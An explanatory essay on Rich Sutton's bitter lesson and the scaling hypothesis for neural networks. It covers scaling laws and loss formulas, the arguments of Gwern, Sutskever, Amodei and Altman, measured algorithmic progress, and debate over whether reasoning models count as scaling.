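# The Scaling Hypothesis and the Bitter Lesson

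## What the bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis claim

The bitter lesson is a claim about the history of artificial intelligence (AI) research, which the computer scientist Rich Sutton put forward in a web essay in March 2019. He wrote that, in the long run, general methods that use more and more computation beat methods into which researchers build their own knowledge of a problem. The scaling hypothesis is a prediction that fairly simple neural networks will become generally intelligent if engineers make them large enough and train them on enough data. People often confuse the two, but a person can hold either one without the other.

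### The basic terms

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple connected units. The strengths of the connections are numbers called parameters, and training adjusts them step by step to improve the network's outputs. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train or run a system, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Connectionism is the tradition of modeling intelligence with neural networks that learn their own connections. Its longtime rival, symbolic AI, represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules, and uses them to reason.

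Training needs a measure of error, and that measure is the loss. For a language model, a network that predicts text, the loss has an exact form. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If p₁, p₂, and so on up to p_T are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that in fact came, then

loss = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T).

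A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero, while one that always gave the right token a one-in-ten chance would have a loss of −ln(1/10), or 2.30 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and the same model has a loss of 3.32 bits. Researchers measure the loss on text that they kept out of training, so that memorising the training text does not lower it.

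In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. OpenAI pretrained each of its GPT language models this way, and made each far larger than the one before. The first (2018) had about 100 million parameters, GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion, and GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They kept GPT-2's design almost unchanged and found that the larger model could often do a new task from a handful of examples in its input, with no further training.

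In reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives a reward based on how well it did, and adjusts itself to earn more reward. It learns from this score, so no one has to supply the right answer.

Sutton's argument also depends on the terms search and learning. Search means working through many possible moves or solutions, computing where each one leads, and choosing the best. Learning means adjusting a system's parameters based on data or experience. Both are general methods. They work in many domains, and they improve with more computation because a search can look further ahead and a learner can adjust more parameters on more examples. Built-in knowledge is whatever designers put into a system instead of letting it learn, such as a rule about which chess positions are good.

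Inductive bias lies between the two. It is anything in a learner's design that makes it prefer some solutions over others before it is trained on any data. For instance, an image network may apply the same small pattern detector at every position in the picture, an operation called convolution. This builds in the assumption that a cat in the left corner is the same sort of thing as a cat in the right corner, without specifying what a cat looks like.

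### Sutton's argument

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) starts from the premise that the cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, and he expects it to keep falling. The best-known example of this trend is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Most researchers nevertheless work as if the computation available to them were fixed. If it were, they would be right to rely on human knowledge, which would be one of the few ways left to improve a system. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, massively more computation becomes available.

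Suppose, for illustration, that the cost of computation halves every two years. By the end of a three-year project, the same budget buys a little under three times as much computation, and a clever piece of domain knowledge can easily be worth more than that. After twenty years, the budget buys about a thousand times as much. A researcher optimising for the project and a field optimising for the two decades will therefore choose different methods, and both choices are reasonable.

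Sutton then reviews computer chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and draws four observations from them. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher, but in the long run it "plateaus and even inhibits further progress". Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which uses search and learning on a larger scale. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because researchers see the approach they favoured lose to one they thought crude.

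Sutton's second observation concedes that building in knowledge works. The third, which matters most to his argument, claims both that knowledge-based methods level off and that they stand in the way of something better. The latter is the stronger claim and needs a mechanism. Sutton grants that using knowledge and using computation "need not run counter to each other", but he thinks that in practice they tend to, for three reasons. Time a researcher spends on one is time not spent on the other, people become psychologically committed to the approach they have invested in, and human knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that make it harder for the system to benefit from more computation. Only the last reason concerns machines. The first two concern researchers and how they spend their careers, so a well-organised laboratory might in principle avoid them. A critic could therefore accept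 every one of Sutton's cases and still think that carefully combining knowledge and computation would have done better.

Sutton draws two general points from this history. The first is the power of methods that keep improving as computation grows, however large it becomes. Search and learning are the two that seem to scale arbitrarily in this way. Second, he argues that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to represent space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries. These are part of the outside world, whose complexity is endless. Designers should build in only the methods that can find and capture this complexity, because building in human discoveries does not show how discovery works.

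The second point goes well beyond the first. A person can agree that scalable methods win and still think that a learner should start with a few notions of space or objects, provided that these do not get in the way of scaling. Sutton's own example of vision fits the second point poorly, because he describes the winning networks as using "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". These involve much less built-in knowledge than the hand-designed features of earlier vision systems, but they are still built-in knowledge about the structure of space. Sutton does not specify how much is too much.

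The bitter lesson also gives no date by which general methods should win. The knowledge-based approach to chess lost in 1997, when a computer built on massive search beat the world champion, and the knowledge-based approach to Go lost twenty years later. If a knowledge-based system is ahead today, Sutton's supporters can always reply that the long run has not arrived. It would count against Sutton if a knowledge-based system kept its lead in some domain while the computation available to its rivals grew by several orders of magnitude.

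### The strong and weak scaling hypotheses

*The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern Branwen, 2020), published shortly after GPT-3 appeared, is the best-known statement of the hypothesis. Branwen's strong scaling hypothesis holds that once researchers have found an architecture (a network's basic design) that scales and that they can apply fairly uniformly to many kinds of problem, they can simply train ever larger networks, and ever more sophisticated behaviour will emerge. He argues that this happens because such behaviour becomes the easiest way for the network to do well on all of its tasks and data. For example, a network trained to predict enough text about arithmetic will at some point do better by learning to add than by storing sums. On this view, powerful networks are scaled-up weak ones, much as human brains look like scaled-up primate brains.

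The strong scaling hypothesis applies once a scalable architecture has been found. Gwern's examples are self-attention (the central mechanism of the GPT models, which lets each token draw on the ones before it) and convolution. The hypothesis therefore allows that ideas mattered, but holds that the essential ones already exist. It also extends beyond text. Gwern described OpenAI as betting that simple reinforcement-learning algorithms on top of large, simple networks would grow powerful with scale.

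In 2020, Gwern attributed the weak scaling hypothesis to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It holds that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the broad competence of a human mind, will need very large amounts of compute, but that researchers must still find the right algorithms, more or less module by module, as if they were copying a mammalian brain. Each module can scale once someone has invented it. On this view, compute matters partly because it speeds up the search for algorithms. Gwern was describing DeepMind from the outside, to explain why it had not built GPT-3 first despite having more money and more people than OpenAI.

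Both scaling hypotheses differ from the claim in Sutton's essay. The bitter lesson is that general methods using more computation will beat methods built on human knowledge. The strong scaling hypothesis is that a particular kind of network, made larger, will be enough to reach general intelligence. Someone could accept the bitter lesson and still think that predicting text is the wrong task to learn from, in which case making language models larger would not be enough. In Sutton's account of speech recognition, general methods won once massive computation was available and researchers had found a way to use it well. The bitter lesson does not imply that anyone has yet found such a way for intelligence as a whole.

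The strong scaling hypothesis could also be true even if the bitter lesson failed, though people notice this less. Scaling a simple network might produce AGI at enormous cost, while a system with some built-in structure might get there sooner or more cheaply. The bitter lesson would then have failed in the case that matters most.

Even Brown and colleagues, who built GPT-3, wrote that scaling up pure prediction was likely to hit limits and that adding a different approach would probably be necessary. They suggested learning the training objective from people, using reinforcement learning, and adding images to give the model a better picture of the world. Whether such additions refute the strong hypothesis or merely extend it depends on what counts as a new idea. Much of the later dispute is over this question, which has no agreed answer.

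### What a scaling law is

The evidence that made the strong hypothesis respectable was a set of curves. One participant in the discussions behind *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) remarked that the growth of abilities with size "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics". A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to measurements in order to relate a model's loss to its size, its training data or its training compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form as

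L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α).

Here C is the quantity that grows, A is a constant, α is the exponent that sets how fast the loss falls, and L∞ is the floor below which the loss cannot fall. This formula is a power law, so plotting the part of the loss above the floor against C on logarithmic axes gives a straight line.

GPT-3's curve has the same form without the floor. As Gwern quotes it,

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048),

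with C in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day, or about 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. GPT-3 took about 3,640 of these units, roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Put that into the formula and the predicted loss is 1.73. The exponent looks tiny, and it is. Multiplying the compute by ten multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.048), which is 0.895, so each tenfold increase cuts the loss by about 10%, whatever the starting point. To halve the loss would take nearly two million times the compute.

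| Training compute, relative to GPT-3 | Petaflop/s-days | Predicted loss (nats per token) | Same loss as a choice among this many equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 3.64 | 2.42 | 11.2 |
| 1/10 | 364 | 1.94 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 3,640 | 1.73 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 36,400 | 1.55 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 3,640,000 | 1.24 | 3.5 |

The last column converts the loss to perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 5.7 means that the model's predictions of the next token were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 5.7 equally likely tokens.

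The bottom two rows are extrapolations. Brown and colleagues followed the trend for two orders of magnitude of compute beyond earlier work and found at most a slight departure from it, which is good evidence for the range they covered. But a formula without a floor must fail somewhere, because it would let the loss sink towards zero, and no one can predict every next word of human writing. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the OpenAI study that the GPT-3 team was extending, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) saw no deviation at the upper end of their data but noted that performance must flatten out before the loss reaches zero. Any floor makes the true gain from a thousandfold increase smaller than the table gives. Researchers also have no settled theory for predicting where the trend will bend. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), why this kind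 of loss follows a power law "remains unclear".

Gwern wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to about 1.73, but he appears to have mixed units. He got the 3.3 by taking the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity, which was roughly 10, so it is in bits. The 1.73 is almost certainly in nats, because Kaplan and colleagues state that they measure loss in nats, and their formula, fitted before GPT-3 existed, gives 1.76 at GPT-3's compute. In nats, GPT-2's loss is about 2.30, so the drop to 1.73 is about a quarter. Even this is approximate, because OpenAI tested each model on held-out text from that model's training data, which differed between the two.

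The correction helps Gwern's argument more than it hurts it. He had asked what a further cut of about 30%, from another thousandfold increase in compute, might bring if a cut of 50% had already brought so much. With the units corrected, GPT-3's new abilities came from a cut of only about 25%, and the next thousandfold increase would bring a cut of about the same size. Gwern said he did not know what abilities that would produce, and knew of no one who did.

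The step from the scaling law to the scaling hypothesis is weak because the curve forecasts a model's loss, but not the loss at which the model will be able to write a working program. The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate "weak" and "strong" hypotheses at this step, but they use the terms differently from Gwern. Their weak hypothesis is that loss on held-out data falls as a power law of compute. Their strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge abruptly and unpredictably as the loss falls. Someone who holds Gwern's weak hypothesis could accept both and still think that AGI needs algorithms nobody has invented. From here on, "strong" and "weak" have Gwern's meaning.

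### Five views

Some researchers hold the strong hypothesis or something close to it, that scale is nearly enough and the remaining work is mostly engineering. Others hold the weak one and expect that important algorithms are still missing and that more compute won't replace them. A more sceptical group accepts that the scaling curves are real but thinks they obscure limits, either because each tenfold increase in scale brings a smaller gain or because a lower loss may not bring real ability. Another group uses the bitter lesson to argue against language models, saying that text is second-hand human knowledge and that a machine should learn from its own experience. A last group rejects the lesson itself, or at least Sutton's second general point, and holds that intelligence needs structure that designers must build in.

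## The view that scale is nearly enough

Proponents of the strong scaling hypothesis think that predicting the next word, which looks like a narrow task, is close to the broadest there is, because almost everything people know leaves some trace in what they write. To keep improving at it, they argue, a network has to learn more and more of what the writers knew. Gwern made the fullest version of this argument in 2020. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made a parallel argument about compression. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who run Anthropic and OpenAI, defend versions of the conclusion today.

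### The pretraining argument

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern follows one network through training and describes what it learns with each drop in loss. He measures loss in bits per character, not per token, and warns that the numbers are only illustrative because they come from his observations of small networks that read text one character at a time.

| Loss (bits per character) | What the network has learned | What it still gets wrong |
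|---|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing | Everything |
| About 5 | How common each letter and the space are | Output is gibberish |
| 3–4 | Which words exist, punctuation, plurals | Correct spelling, no sense |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to appear together | No grammar |
| About 2 | Word order and some syntax | Facts the wrong way round |
| 1–2 | Pronouns, genre, a few human-sounding sentences | Someone alive is dead ten sentences later |
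| About 0.7 | What a human reader knows | |

The early gains are large and come easily, and the later ones are tiny. One of Gwern's examples is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A network that can't connect names with pronouns has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit to its loss. The sentence has 73 characters, so this adds only about 0.014 bits per character, although any human reader would notice the mistake at once. Gwern estimates that subtler errors, such as losing track of who is dead, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

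Gwern concludes that "the last bits are deepest". Once a network has learned spelling, grammar and common facts, it can close the remaining gap with human readers only by getting right the cases where a person would stop and think, such as whether ice cream melts or hardens in a freezer, who is deceiving whom at a dinner party, or where an essay is heading. He compares this with ordinary life, where nearly everyone walks downstairs equally well but people differ in rare decisions, one of which can put somebody in jail. He asks how anyone could say that a network didn't understand if it could predict every string of text as well as a person can.

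In *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022), an interview with the podcaster Spencer Greenberg, Sutskever made the same point with a detective story. On the last page, the detective is about to name the culprit, and the next word is the name. A system that predicts this word well must have followed the plot. Sutskever added that understanding is nebulous, but researchers can easily measure how well a network predicts text, so they can work on prediction directly.

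His example also illustrates how little training rewards insight. Suppose the novel is 100,000 tokens long and has ten suspects. Going from a blind guess to certainty saves log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, once in the whole book. That is about 0.00003 bits per token, probably less than a network could save by learning a little about how the author uses commas.

### The compression argument

Sutskever was puzzled that pretraining, which trains a model to predict raw data, helps at all with the tasks people care about, such as translating or answering questions. In a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, he offered an answer that he dated to work at OpenAI in 2016. The LessWrong post *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"* reproduces a transcript of the talk.

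Prediction and compression are the same problem. A program that gives the next symbol a probability p can store that symbol in about −log₂ p bits, so adding up a network's loss over a file gives the length of the compressed file. Now take two files. X is a large pile of raw text, and Y holds examples of a task that someone cares about. A good compressor that receives both together should do no worse than it does on each alone:

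C(X, Y) ≤ C(X) + C(Y).

Any saving comes from patterns that X and Y share. Raw text therefore helps with the task to the extent that the two share structure, and a better compressor finds more of it.

The ideal compressor would replace a file with the shortest program that prints it. The length of this program is the file's Kolmogorov complexity, K(X). For any other compressor C,

K(X) ≤ |C(X)| + |C| + a constant,

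where |C(X)| is the length of the file after C has compressed it and |C| is the length of C's own code. The reason is that C's code, with the compressed file attached, is already a program that prints X. No computer can find the shortest program in general. But a neural network is a small computer, and Sutskever argues that training searches through the programs it can run. A larger network can run more of them and so comes closer to the ideal.

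Sutskever backed the theory with image GPT, a network that OpenAI trained in 2020 to predict the next pixel of a picture. The better a model predicted pixels, the better a simple classifier could identify the object in the picture from the model's internal activity. The method reached 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs. On ImageNet, a larger and harder set, it fell slightly short of the best methods that learn without labels, and he attributed the gap to a lack of compute.

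The theory guarantees only that nobody could get more out of the same data than the ideal compressor, and Sutskever accepts that the data may contain nothing useful. The mathematics does not show that ordinary training finds a short program inside a network of practical size, and Sutskever said that "lots of waving of hands" was still needed.

He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023 that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He used this to answer the objection that a machine that imitates human text can never surpass humans. If the network has learned how thoughts and feelings produce behaviour, he argued, it should be able to extrapolate what a person with far greater insight would do, even if no such person exists.

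### Why a large network would not just memorise

A network with 175 billion parameters might lower its loss by memorizing its training text without learning anything general. Gwern explains why it might generalize instead by combining several theories that he describes as unsettled. In his account, a large network contains a vast number of small sub-networks, each a possible solution. The sub-networks that fit accidents in the data make different errors, which average out and leave a preference for simple solutions.

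Training first finds the sub-networks that memorise examples or rely on superficial cues, and if the model or the data are small, it ends there. With enough varied data, memorising takes up more of the network than a general method would, so a network should eventually learn to add instead of storing sums. Gwern guesses that it could store tens of thousands of sums in the space needed for a general addition procedure, but there are ten billion pairs of numbers with up to five digits. Gwern explains GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the same way: when the text contains enough slightly different tasks, learning a general method for working out the task is more efficient than learning each one separately.

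He also cites experiments with CoinRun, a video game that generates its own levels. Agents trained on hundreds of levels memorised those levels and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to handle levels they had never seen. The result supports his claim that breadth pushes a network from memorising to generalising, but it does not show how much breadth a harder ability needs.

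### Amodei's "Big Blob of Compute"

Amodei holds a broader version of the hypothesis, which he set out in an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He dates the document to 2017 but also recalls that GPT-1 had just come out, which would make it 2018. He described it to Patel in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, which Fortune (2026) dates to 13 February. The document was not mainly about language models, since OpenAI was then also working on robotics and game-playing.

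As Amodei remembers it, clever techniques and new methods don't matter very much, and about seven things do: raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can "scale to the moon", and two things related to normalisation and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside the network stable as it trains.

This list leaves more room for ideas than the slogan does. Someone has to choose the objective and gather the data, and researchers needed years to achieve numerical stability. The list has no separate entry for architecture, and the hypothesis's supporters disagree about how much architecture matters. Sutskever told Greenberg that the transformer, the self-attention design behind the GPT models, helped make GPT-3 possible. GPT-3 could use about 2,000 words of context, while nobody had got past about a hundred with the older recurrent networks,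 which read text one step at a time. Gwern thinks even recurrent networks would probably have worked, at greater expense.

Amodei told Patel that he still holds the hypothesis and has seen little that conflicts with it. Laboratories now add a long phase of reinforcement learning after pretraining, and he says this phase scales in "just the same" way. Other companies have reported that scores on mathematics contests rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time, and he says Anthropic sees the same across many kinds of task. Patel objected that nobody has published a scaling law for reinforcement learning comparable to the ones for pretraining, which leaves outsiders with much less to check.

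Patel also asked why laboratories build training environments to teach a model to use a web browser or a spreadsheet if the model is close to learning as people do. Amodei answered by pointing to the history of GPT. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow body of fiction, and it predicted other kinds of text poorly. Models began to generalise with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on a broad range of internet text. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to follow the same course as training expands from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks, with each environment adding breadth as each web page did.

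He concedes it is puzzling that models see trillions of words in pretraining, far more than any human does. He tentatively suggests that evolution gives the human brain some initial structure, whereas a model starts from random numbers, so pretraining supplies some of what humans get from evolution as well as some of what they learn in childhood. He says he does not know the full answer and guesses that it probably doesn't matter.

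### Altman's logarithm

Altman wrote in *Three Observations* (February 2025) that the intelligence of a model "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". He mainly means training compute, data and inference compute (the compute a model uses when it answers). Each tenfold increase in resources would then add the same amount of intelligence, whether spending rises from $10 million to $100 million or from $1 billion to $10 billion.

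Altman's claim depends on the unit of intelligence, which he does not give. If the scaling law has no floor, taking logarithms gives ln L = ln A − α ln C. If one unit of intelligence means a fixed percentage cut in loss, his claim about training compute restates the scaling law. If it means something people would recognise as intelligence, such as the difficulty of the problems a model can solve, his claim is new and needs its own evidence.

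Logarithmic returns also make spending less attractive, since each equal gain in intelligence costs ten times as much as the last. Altman's case for spending therefore rests on another of his observations, that the economic value of steadily rising intelligence grows faster than exponentially. Larger models give a better return than smaller ones only if each step multiplies value by more than ten.

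By 2026, "scale" covered more than training larger networks on more text. Amodei includes reinforcement learning and Altman includes running time. This is partly a return to the original idea, since Gwern had already included simple reinforcement learning in 2020. But the broader the term becomes, the harder it is to say what would count as a failure of scaling. A 2026 essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge goes furthest, claiming that if AI can't do something, this is only because the bitter lesson hasn't reached that far yet. The writer admits to exaggerating slightly, but if the claim is taken literally, no failure could count against it.

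Altman's remarks that year were more guarded than his reputation suggests. At Stanford in June, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, he said that betting against the scaling of language models "feels quite misguided". As evidence, he cited an OpenAI model that had disproved a mathematical conjecture that able people had failed to settle. He also said that language models still seemed much worse than people at very long tasks that need a lot of judgement. On another occasion in 2026, he bet that researchers would find a new architecture as big an improvement as the transformer was over its predecessor. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, took this as an admission of defeat. Marcus's title overstates the words he quotes, in which Altman said that a large gain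 was there to find, not that AGI was impossible without it.

### From a perfect predictor to a trainable one

Gwern calls the pretraining argument "logically impeccable" but says it never convinced him. A perfect predictor would have to understand, but many procedures in computer science are perfect in theory and useless in practice because they would need a computer larger than the universe. He lists ways prediction could have been one of them. Learning to reason might have taken more text than exists. The networks might have needed to be impossibly large, or the architecture's performance might have leveled off early. Or models might have kept learning surface patterns and more facts without ever learning anything deeper.

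That last possibility is the most serious, because Gwern's own account predicts something close to it. His *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) notes that a model will memorise an enormous number of facts before reasoning becomes worth learning, since facts lower the loss often and reasoning helps only once in a great while. The detective novel shows how rare those occasions can be. The pretraining argument predicts the order in which abilities should arrive, but not when they will.

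The essay *larger language models may disappoint you*, on the forum LessWrong, points out that even if adding compute and data eventually turns a language model into an AGI, a noticeable gain in intelligence could take ten times more compute or 10¹⁰⁰ times more. The scaling curves are useful for forecasting only if that number is small. Beren (2026), in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, adds that scaling depends on the data, which must be complex enough that a model never finishes learning them, yet regular enough to be learnable, with harder and rarer features following easier ones almost without a gap. Human writing may be like this, but other data may not be, so success with text is weak evidence that every domain will scale as smoothly.

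Gwern answers his own doubts by pointing out that scaling worked. GPT-3 stayed on the curve and learned to learn from examples, which nobody had designed it to do. In 2022 he reported that the curves still had not bent. This is good evidence against an early plateau, especially because many researchers had expected one. It is weaker evidence of how far models remain from human performance. In 2020, Gwern guessed from patchy benchmarks that GPT-3 made about twice the prediction error of a human. By an extrapolation he called irresponsible, closing the gap would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. That would have cost roughly $10 trillion at the time, or about $1 billion by 2038 if costs kept halving every 16 months.

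Sutskever also hedged. He told Patel in 2023 that the exact paradigm of the time was quite likely not the final form of AGI and that the data would one day run out. By 2025 he was telling Patel that his new company was "squarely an age of research company". Amodei has become more confident. He told Patel that he gave the hypothesis about a 50% chance when he first saw scaling work in 2019, and that he now puts 90% on reaching "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years.

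Apart from wars and corporate collapse, most of Amodei's remaining doubt concerns work that nobody can check quickly, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. This overlaps with the long, judgement-heavy tasks on which Altman says models lag. Reinforcement learning needs a score, and these tasks don't come with one. Amodei says that skills already carry over substantially from tasks with a checkable answer to tasks without one. A laboratory could test this by training a model further on checkable tasks alone, then having experts judge whether its other work had improved, without telling them which version produced which work.

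## The view that scale needs new algorithms

Many researchers accept the scaling curves and the bitter lesson but still think general intelligence will require new algorithms. They read Sutton's essay as advice to look for algorithms that keep improving as compute grows. Their position resembles the weak scaling hypothesis that Gwern attributed to DeepMind in 2020, although few of them expect to copy a brain module by module. They disagree about how much is missing. Some want one or two additions to today's language models, while Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants a different kind of model.

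### The right amount of structure

In *Stanford CS25*, a lecture given on 11 April 2024 (Stanford, 2024), Hyung Won Chung, then a researcher at OpenAI, turned the bitter lesson into a working rule. He started from a chart of Sutton's in which the same sum of money buys ten times more compute every five years. He then sketched the performance of three imaginary methods against compute. The method with the most built-in structure does best when compute is scarce but levels off as compute grows. A method with less structure hardly works at first, then overtakes it. A third, with even less structure, needs far more compute before it works at all.

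A researcher who always chose the most general method would spend years on something that did not work. Chung advises adding whatever structure is best for the compute, data and algorithms available now, and removing it when compute grows. He thinks researchers are good at adding structure but bad at removing it, because they can publish a clever new component but get very little credit for taking one out. Sutton left open how much built-in knowledge is too much, and Chung answers that it depends on the available compute.

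Chung's worked example is the transformer. The original 2017 design had an encoder to read the input and a decoder to write the output. GPT-3 and most later language models use only a decoder and treat input and output as one stream of text. Chung converted the first design into the second step by step and found four differences.

| Structure in the encoder-decoder | Chung's reason for dropping it |
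|---|---|
| Separate parameters for input and output | This suited translation from English to German, but a general model should pool what it learns in both languages, and in a chat one turn's output is part of the next turn's input |
| A separate mechanism that lets the output draw on the input | Ordinary self-attention can do both jobs |
| Every decoder layer reads only the encoder's last layer | This seemed harmless with 24 layers but might become a bottleneck with many more |
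| Input tokens can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones | This added about 20 points on a question-answering test in 2018, by his recollection, but mattered little at scale, and it makes a chatbot reprocess the conversation at every turn |

He also described a result that surprised him at Google. His team took pretrained models and trained them further to follow instructions, using 1,832 academic tasks. The team spent nearly all its time on PaLM, a decoder-only model, and about three days on T5, an encoder-decoder, yet T5 gained more. Chung guesses that the tasks had long inputs and short answers, since short answers are easier to grade, and so happened to fit the encoder-decoder assumption that input and output are different kinds of thing.

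That is a guess about one result, and Chung called his evidence on the fourth difference highly anecdotal. His notion of structure is also unclear. He says that structure limits a model's degrees of freedom, but by that measure the decoder-only design is in some ways stricter than the encoder-decoder. It uses one set of parameters instead of two, and it prevents every token from attending to later ones. It does, however, drop an assumption about the task. The vision transformer, which drops convolution, is a clearer example of loosening a constraint. Deciding which assumptions will stop being useful takes judgement, and is much easier in hindsight.

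### Algorithmic gains that grow with compute

Chung's curves were illustrative, but Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured real ones in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The paper set out to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language-model pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Such estimates are expressed as a compute-equivalent gain. If a new method needs C/f operations to reach the loss that the old method reaches with C, the gain is f.

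Most forecasts treat f as a constant, a discount that is the same at every budget. It need not be. Suppose that, above the floor, the old method's loss is A × C^(−α) and the new method's is B × C^(−β). Setting the old loss at C equal to the new loss at C/f gives

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β).

The gain is constant when the two exponents are equal, because C drops out, and it keeps growing with compute when the new method has the steeper curve. In the second case the gain can start below 1, so the better method looks worse with little compute, as in Chung's sketch.

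Gundlach and colleagues first took a small modern transformer and replaced its components one at a time with older versions, such as an earlier way of normalising the numbers inside the network. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together, including the gain from switching to the transformer, would give a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the recurrent network that transformers replaced, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

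They then trained both kinds of network at several sizes. A transformer without the refinements made since 2017 improved with compute at almost the same rate as a modern one, so those refinements reduced the compute needed by a roughly constant factor. The LSTM improved more slowly, so the transformer's advantage in compute efficiency grew from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one, and was about 77-fold at the amounts of compute used in 2017. The team extended the curves to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of a large training run in 2023, and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM.

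| Source of the gain at 2023 budgets | Gain | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from the LSTM to the transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better split of compute between parameters and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 12% |

The second row concerns a mistake that came from working at small scale. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most extra compute into larger networks. In 2022 a DeepMind team corrected this, finding that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. The two recipes hardly differ in the range Kaplan's team tested but diverge beyond it.

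The 352-fold figure is the most important number here and the least certain. It is extrapolated far beyond the data, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the figure is sensitive to the LSTM's exponent and that years of tuning might have improved the LSTM, as they did the transformer. Their total still falls short of the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5, and they ran no experiments on the choice of training data.

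Both camps can cite these results. The transformer contributed more than all the other improvements combined, which supports those waiting for another such invention. But once the transformer existed, the other improvements added only about a tenfold gain by 2023, while the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, or nearly 5,000-fold in six years. This is roughly what the strong scaling hypothesis predicts once a scalable architecture exists.

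The results also indicate the size of the leap Altman bet on in 2026, when he said that one as big as the transformer was still to come. A 352-fold saving equals about four years of growth in training budgets. Marcus, who quotes the remark, adds in brackets that Altman would look for the breakthrough with AI's help.

Forecasters should also check which algorithm a new one is being compared with, because the choice affects the measured rate of progress. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, are about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at any amount of compute. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models therefore shows no algorithmic progress when compared with ordinary transformers, but improves by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, entirely because the later models use more compute.

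### Reasoning models as a second way to spend compute

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, gave the two camps something new to disagree about. It is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Sutskever described the basic training method in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. The model works on a problem, sometimes for hundreds of thousands of steps. A grader scores the final solution, and training uses that one score to adjust every step that led to it.

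Training a reasoning model with reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute. In pretraining, the model can learn from every token of text, whereas a pass-or-fail grade in reinforcement learning carries at most one bit, however long the attempt, and the model has to generate the whole attempt to get it. Sutskever said, based on posts on Twitter, that companies were already using more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. A reasoning model can also use more compute after training, by reasoning longer about harder questions.

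People who call this an algorithmic advance point out that somebody had to find the method, and that nobody had predicted its results from pretraining curves. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though it made answers more expensive. Sutskever said that the work behind o1 was not especially compute-heavy, which suggests that it was limited more by ideas than by compute.

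People who call it more scaling reply that the ingredients were old and general. Gwern had already counted reinforcement learning as part of the strong scaling hypothesis, and Amodei says it scales as pretraining did. On this account, laboratories began to scale reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

Both descriptions fit the same events, an idea followed by a long rise in spending. They differ on whether laboratories can reliably find the next such idea when they need it. If they can, a forecaster can treat new ideas as part of the trend; otherwise, the trend depends on a discovery whose timing nobody can predict. Sutskever doubted that the word "scaling" was still useful, and asked of such methods, "Is this scaling or is it just using your resources?"

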